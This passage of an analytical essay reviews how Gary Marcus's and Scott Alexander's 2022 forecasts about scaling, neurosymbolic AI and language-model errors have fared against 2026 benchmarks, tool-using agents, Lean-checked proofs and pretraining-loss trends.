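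Contamination is a fair worry about any published prompt, but Marcus had no evidence that it happened here, and one of his own tests suggests it was not the full explanation. He tried a prompt that was not one of the five, and GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. Marcus called GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2.

Alexander had found a failure of his own when he asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key. The model could not get every detail right, although most of them came from prompts it had just drawn perfectly. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expected the problem to disappear when an AI could draw part of a picture, check the prompt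 and then continue.

### Image models in late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a test of the newest models on Alexander's fox or Marcus's stage, but there are results for similar prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores on GenEval, an older test of simple objects, colors, counts and relations, have risen from 61% in 2023 to about 90%. Models can therefore now handle most prompts like the one about the two cubes.

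They then put together 801 prompts, making them as hard as they could while still allowing a clear verdict. One is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement on 23.9% of the prompts. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 40.5% by writing a program that draws the picture, though its pictures were less attractive.

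The prompts were chosen for their difficulty, so low scores are unsurprising, and OpenAI's image models have been improving, from 5.2% for the first of the series tested to 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a newer model in November. Still, the compass prompt is short, and a child could see whether the needle points at the sun. With a year to go, Marcus's prediction about easy counterexamples seems fairly likely to hold. His explanation for them is less certain, because the failures could have causes other than inherent limits.

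The results partly support Alexander's idea about planning. When a language model rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 14.9% to 33%. The image model had failed nearly all of the dice-style tasks on its own, but it got more than half of them right with the rewritten prompts. On spatial arrangement, the old weakness, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

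### Implied meanings and BIG-bench

Marcus also argued more generally that some abilities might not improve with size at all. In October 2022 he said the most vivid illustration was a test in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The test used 600 exchanges from a public dataset in which the answer implies yes or no without saying so. For example, if one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other answers "I wore gloves", the answer means no. A language model passed an item if it gave the right reading a higher probability than the wrong one. The best model at the time scored 80.6%. Marcus wrote that if performance leveled off at about 80% on even one important task like this, it might be "game over for scaling".

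Scores kept rising after that. In the final version of the paper, GPT-4 scored about 82%, and 86.5% when its prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. People averaged 86.2%, less than six points above the score that had worried Marcus. Models kept getting one exchange wrong, in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and the reply is "You can't rely on it". GPT-4 got it wrong under all six wordings of the prompt, but got it right under five of the six when it reasoned first.

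The same results partly support Marcus on size. Models trained only to predict text, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, stayed near 60% without examples, where guessing gives 50%. The models that did well had been trained further on a wide range of instructions. The clearest comparison is between a 52-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere and a version of it given this extra training. With five examples, the original scored 65% and the retrained version 75%. Ruis and colleagues did find that some of the models without this training improved with size, and they estimated by drawing a straight line that GPT-3 would match people at 642 billion parameters. That forecast is weak because it rests on so few points, and the instruction-trained models matched people first.

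Marcus drew a similar lesson from BIG-bench, a very large collection of tests for language models whose paper had 442 authors. By his account, larger models did better on many tasks but barely improved on others, and the authors concluded that further progress on some problems would "require new approaches, rather than scale alone". Ruis and colleagues point out that BIG-bench had tested only models without the later kinds of training. BIG-bench was good evidence against relying on size alone, but it couldn't show how the same networks would perform after different training.

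### Simple questions in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, is the most direct recent test of Marcus's complaint. It contains 544 questions that are easy for people and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. Some involve counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and others involve following a simple rule or spotting a false premise. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

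To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times and estimated how often it would get all four variants right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 86%. If errors were scattered at random, 97% accuracy per answer would give only about 61% ($0.97^{16}$), so the errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Davis was worried about the second kind in 2022, because a single rerun can make such a mistake seem to have disappeared.

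Kelly and colleagues also selected questions in a similar way to Alexander, keeping a question only if at least one of a small group of earlier models had failed it at least once. The high scores show that the newest models answer nearly all of these questions, but because of this selection they can't measure how much models have improved.

People also made mistakes. Individual raters answered the original question from each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had removed questions that people found hard. One question was about a made-up event, and three out of four raters answered it with the name of a real treaty. But each rater answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

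Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the remaining wrong answers. The models did worst on the visual questions, which people found easiest. More reasoning time helped a lot with text but much less with pictures. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, ignoring a detail that the researchers had changed. Such errors are very close to what Marcus means by pattern-matching without understanding, and they have become uncommon but have not gone away.

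### Power without understanding

Alexander also argued that even if Marcus were right about world models, language models might never do what people do and still be "powerful/effective/dangerous too". He imagined alien archaeologists who study an AI that has killed all humans and decide that it was only matching patterns from the lives of Alexander the Great and Caesar. The archaeologists might be right, but that would not have helped the humans. People had already been surprised by how much narrow systems could do, from beating grandmasters at chess to predicting how proteins fold.

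A list of silly mistakes is good evidence about whether to trust a system with a task that allows no errors, but it reveals little about what the system can achieve at its best.

Alexander also gave a 66% chance that before 2030 somebody would release a language model based on deep learning that makes "few or no embarrassing errors" on practical reasoning problems. He suggested that it might beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. Marcus thought the term "deep learning based" was too loose, because it could cover a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen parts.

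With three years left, the forecast looks likely to come true for written questions. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, was designed so that people without special knowledge would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench website had said that they outperformed every model tested, when the best was Claude Fable at 81.9%, but it had crossed out that statement by November 2026. Nine is a small sample, but these people were presumably harder to beat than a ten-year-old. Alexander did not define "few", and if questions about pictures count, the best models of 2026 still make mistakes that a child would not.

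## Did later progress come from scale alone, or from symbolic tools as well?

Better answers could come from bigger networks, different training, or ordinary programs running alongside the network. In June 2022 Marcus and Alexander each estimated the probability that AGI would need particular advances. Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI required a paradigm shift (a change of method and not just of size) and an 80% chance that symbol manipulation would be part of the answer.

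Alexander's forecasts are easy to misread because they were nested. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3, a 66% chance that it would do so without a paradigm shift centered on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems, and a 40% chance that it would do so without any further paradigm shift. Marcus subtracted 66 from 100 and credited Alexander with a 34% chance for symbols. But the 66% covers only descendants of GPT-3. The chance of a descendant with a neurosymbolic shift is 90 − 66 = 24%, and the other 10% goes to AGI with a different ancestry, which might or might not use symbols. Alexander's forecasts therefore imply a chance for symbols between 24% and 34%, less than half of Marcus's own estimate.

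They also had different ideas of what a shift was. Alexander's 40% allowed future AI to differ from the AI of 2022 about as much as the AI of 2022 differed from that of 2015, a period that included the introduction of the transformer in 2017. Marcus preferred to count as a shift anything outside a brief description of the methods then in use, tweeted by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a postdoctoral researcher in Edinburgh. Marcus put the odds below 20% that scaling could reach AGI with only the standard network designs (convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers). He thought it would certainly be a paradigm shift if a language model were just one component of a larger system, with a memory for symbolic statements that it could read and write.

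Marcus's promise about GPT-10 concerned a model that would be just a bigger GPT-3. The leading models of 2026 are not a clean test of it, because their developers also train them further with feedback and rewards and connect them to search engines and programming tools. If one of them can explain why a character in a film is lying, that doesn't show that size alone was enough.

### From a calculator to a coding agent

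One hybrid, MRKL, already existed when Marcus made these forecasts. In this design from the company AI21, which Marcus called explicitly neurosymbolic, a language model hands some questions to other programs. If someone asks how many eggs there are in 347 boxes of 12, plus 29 loose ones, the language model translates the question into 347 × 12 + 29. A calculator works out 4,193, and the language model puts the number into a sentence. The calculator does the arithmetic reliably, but the answer will still be wrong if the language model mistranslates the question, for example by writing 347 + 12 instead of 347 × 12.

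Models that write code go further because they make their own tools. The network writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the output or error message goes back to the network. The network can then fix the program and try again. A coding agent repeats this many times, opening files, editing them and running tests until the job is done.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows what a network gains from using a symbolic program. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Marcus recounts in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that researchers at Apple found language models could handle a few disks but failed with more. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 32,767 for fifteen, so a network that writes out every move has thousands of chances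 to make a mistake. A program needs only one rule: to move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the $n-1$ on top of it. The same rule works for any $n$, which is the algebra-like use of variables that Marcus had asked for.

### Who was vindicated?

By July 2025 Marcus thought events had proved him right. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he accused people in machine learning of trying for decades to suppress the neurosymbolic approach and then confirming its value by accident. OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, could both run code, and both did better on some hard tests when allowed to.

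Such comparisons are good evidence that tools help, but they don't show how much of the progress since 2022 came from tools, because they keep the network the same. To find that out, somebody would also have to test an old network with the new tools. GPT-2 would presumably have gained very little from being able to run programs, since it could hardly write one.

Marcus made a bolder claim in 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a 3,167-line piece of the program, much of it an IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points, which he thought the founders of AI would have recognized at once. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

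This doesn't follow, because almost all software is full of IF-THEN rules, including the websites through which people use chatbots. The leak shows that Anthropic needed a lot of conventional code around its network, but not how much of the agent's ability comes from that code. If most of it came from the rules, anyone could have attached the leaked program to a much weaker model and had an equally good agent.

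Other critics object that a network choosing to run a program is not the design Marcus called for, and that he has quietly retreated from "language models are the wrong approach" to "language models that run code are fine". This is a little unfair, because he wrote in 2018 that deep learning should remain as one tool among many, and he praised MRKL well before tool use was common. His June 2022 definition of a paradigm shift also fits a coding agent fairly well, although the notes an agent keeps in files are mostly ordinary prose, not symbolic statements.

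On the other hand, the network uses what it learned in training to work out which program will solve a user's problem. Nobody at Anthropic specifies the program in advance. This approach is at least as close to de Freitas's view of symbols as to Marcus's. Marcus regards today's hybrids as only a starting point and still wants systems built around explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models.

LeCun agrees with Marcus that scale is not enough but rejects his neurosymbolic remedy. According to Scientific American, he has called such approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Combining the two is difficult because ordinary training works by small adjustments and needs an output that also changes slightly, whereas a rule either applies or doesn't. Reinforcement learning offers a way around this. The training program only has to check whether the whole attempt succeeded, and can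 then make the network's choices in successful attempts more likely, without calculating how a tiny change in a parameter would have affected a tool such as a calculator.

Sutton stands by "The Bitter Lesson", and in the same article he says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element" is probably a mistake. This is a strong objection to filling a system with hand-written facts about the world. It is a weaker objection to giving a network a programming language, because the language, though also made by hand, contains no theory of the problem the network has to solve.

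### Proofs that a computer can check

Aaronson suggested in 2022 that original mathematical proofs would be a good test of larger models. In 2026, AI systems produced many such proofs, often with the help of the symbolic program Lean.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$ and their sum as $2(m+n)$, and Lean confirms that this follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the proof gives the sum as $2mn$ instead, Lean rejects it. Lean can fill in some routine steps by itself, but the ideas have to come from a person or a neural network.

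A strict checker greatly helps a network that produces many ideas, some of them wrong. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed retracting, while several without one had. Marcus was right in 2022 to list formal proof among the strengths of symbols.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a large batch of results from an unreleased model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that the company had not described the model's design, its training or how often it failed. He could not tell whether the model had written complete proofs for Lean to check afterwards or had consulted Lean repeatedly while writing them. He wrote that the results might be a real step toward AGI, or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" with no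 generality.

That was a fair complaint, because the way Lean is used affects how much of the result comes from the network alone. If Lean only checks a finished proof, the network found the proof without symbolic help. If Lean rejects one attempt after another and the network learns from each rejection, Lean is part of the search. Lean can also grade practice proofs during training, and the network would then benefit from it even when later working without it.

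The Riemann hypothesis came next. It is roughly the claim that the number of primes up to any $n$ is very close to the number expected if each whole number $x$ were prime with probability $1/\ln x$. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

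In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but warned against reading too much into it. Alpöge had guided the AI for months, and Marcus did not think it could have succeeded alone. The work also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that a large community spent years building. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. The result reminded Marcus of Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997, an astonishing feat of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

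His point about the human guide doesn't hold for all of the year's mathematics. The best counterexample concerns 3-SAT, a problem about lists of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that even the best method would need exponentially many steps, at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero.

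*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so however small $c$ is, the method needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps once $n is large enough. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input", which is about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

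AI models also wrote the Lean version of the proof, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic didn't say in its short statement whether the model ran programs or used Lean while it was looking for the algorithm. The result therefore shows that a model can make a major discovery without a person steering it, but not without symbolic tools. It is hard to see how anybody could have managed the Riemann proof without Lean, since no person could check 17.4 million lines.

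Marcus's doubt about whether success will spread beyond checkable fields is harder to answer. Software is checkable too, because programs can be tested, so his two best examples of hybrids both come from fields where a machine can check the work. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software. Models have also improved on everyday trick questions, where no proof checker can help, though the short answers to these questions are easy to grade. A tougher test would be work such as planning a company's strategy, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right.

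### Better training and better prediction

The networks themselves also changed. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning. The standard measure of pretraining is pretraining loss, which averages the same $-\log p$ as Gato's training objective over text the model has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

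In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. He thinks that most other techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, which is close to what de Freitas believed in 2022. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

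Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining loss. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the training that follows pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and he credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss leaves out this later stage of training, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

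This is strong evidence that enlarging GPT-3 would not have been enough. It is weaker evidence for Marcus's preferred alternative, because reinforcement learning is another way to train a neural network. Developers can also scale it up by using more computation, so a supporter of de Freitas could count it as scaling. Among models that anyone can download, the later stages of training seem to account for about half of recent progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve 52% as fast as the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%.

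Pretraining then sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, writing for the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In their simplest form these laws are

$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

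where $C$ is the amount of computation, $E$ is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Each doubling of $C$ removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains above $E$, so each doubling brings a smaller improvement than the last. For the loss to fall faster, OpenAI must have increased its computation much more quickly than before, or got more out of the same amount.

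*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining still had room to improve, which counts against Marcus's suspicion in 2022 that it might be hitting a wall. The figures don't show that size was responsible. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with a lot of unused computing power. On this account, both scale and research contributed to the progress.

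Better data probably mattered as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small networks using the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models. The largest companies train at a much greater scale, where the proportions could be different.

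It is also unclear how much the faster fall in loss has improved what models can do. METR noted on December 5 that two indexes of model capability show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.
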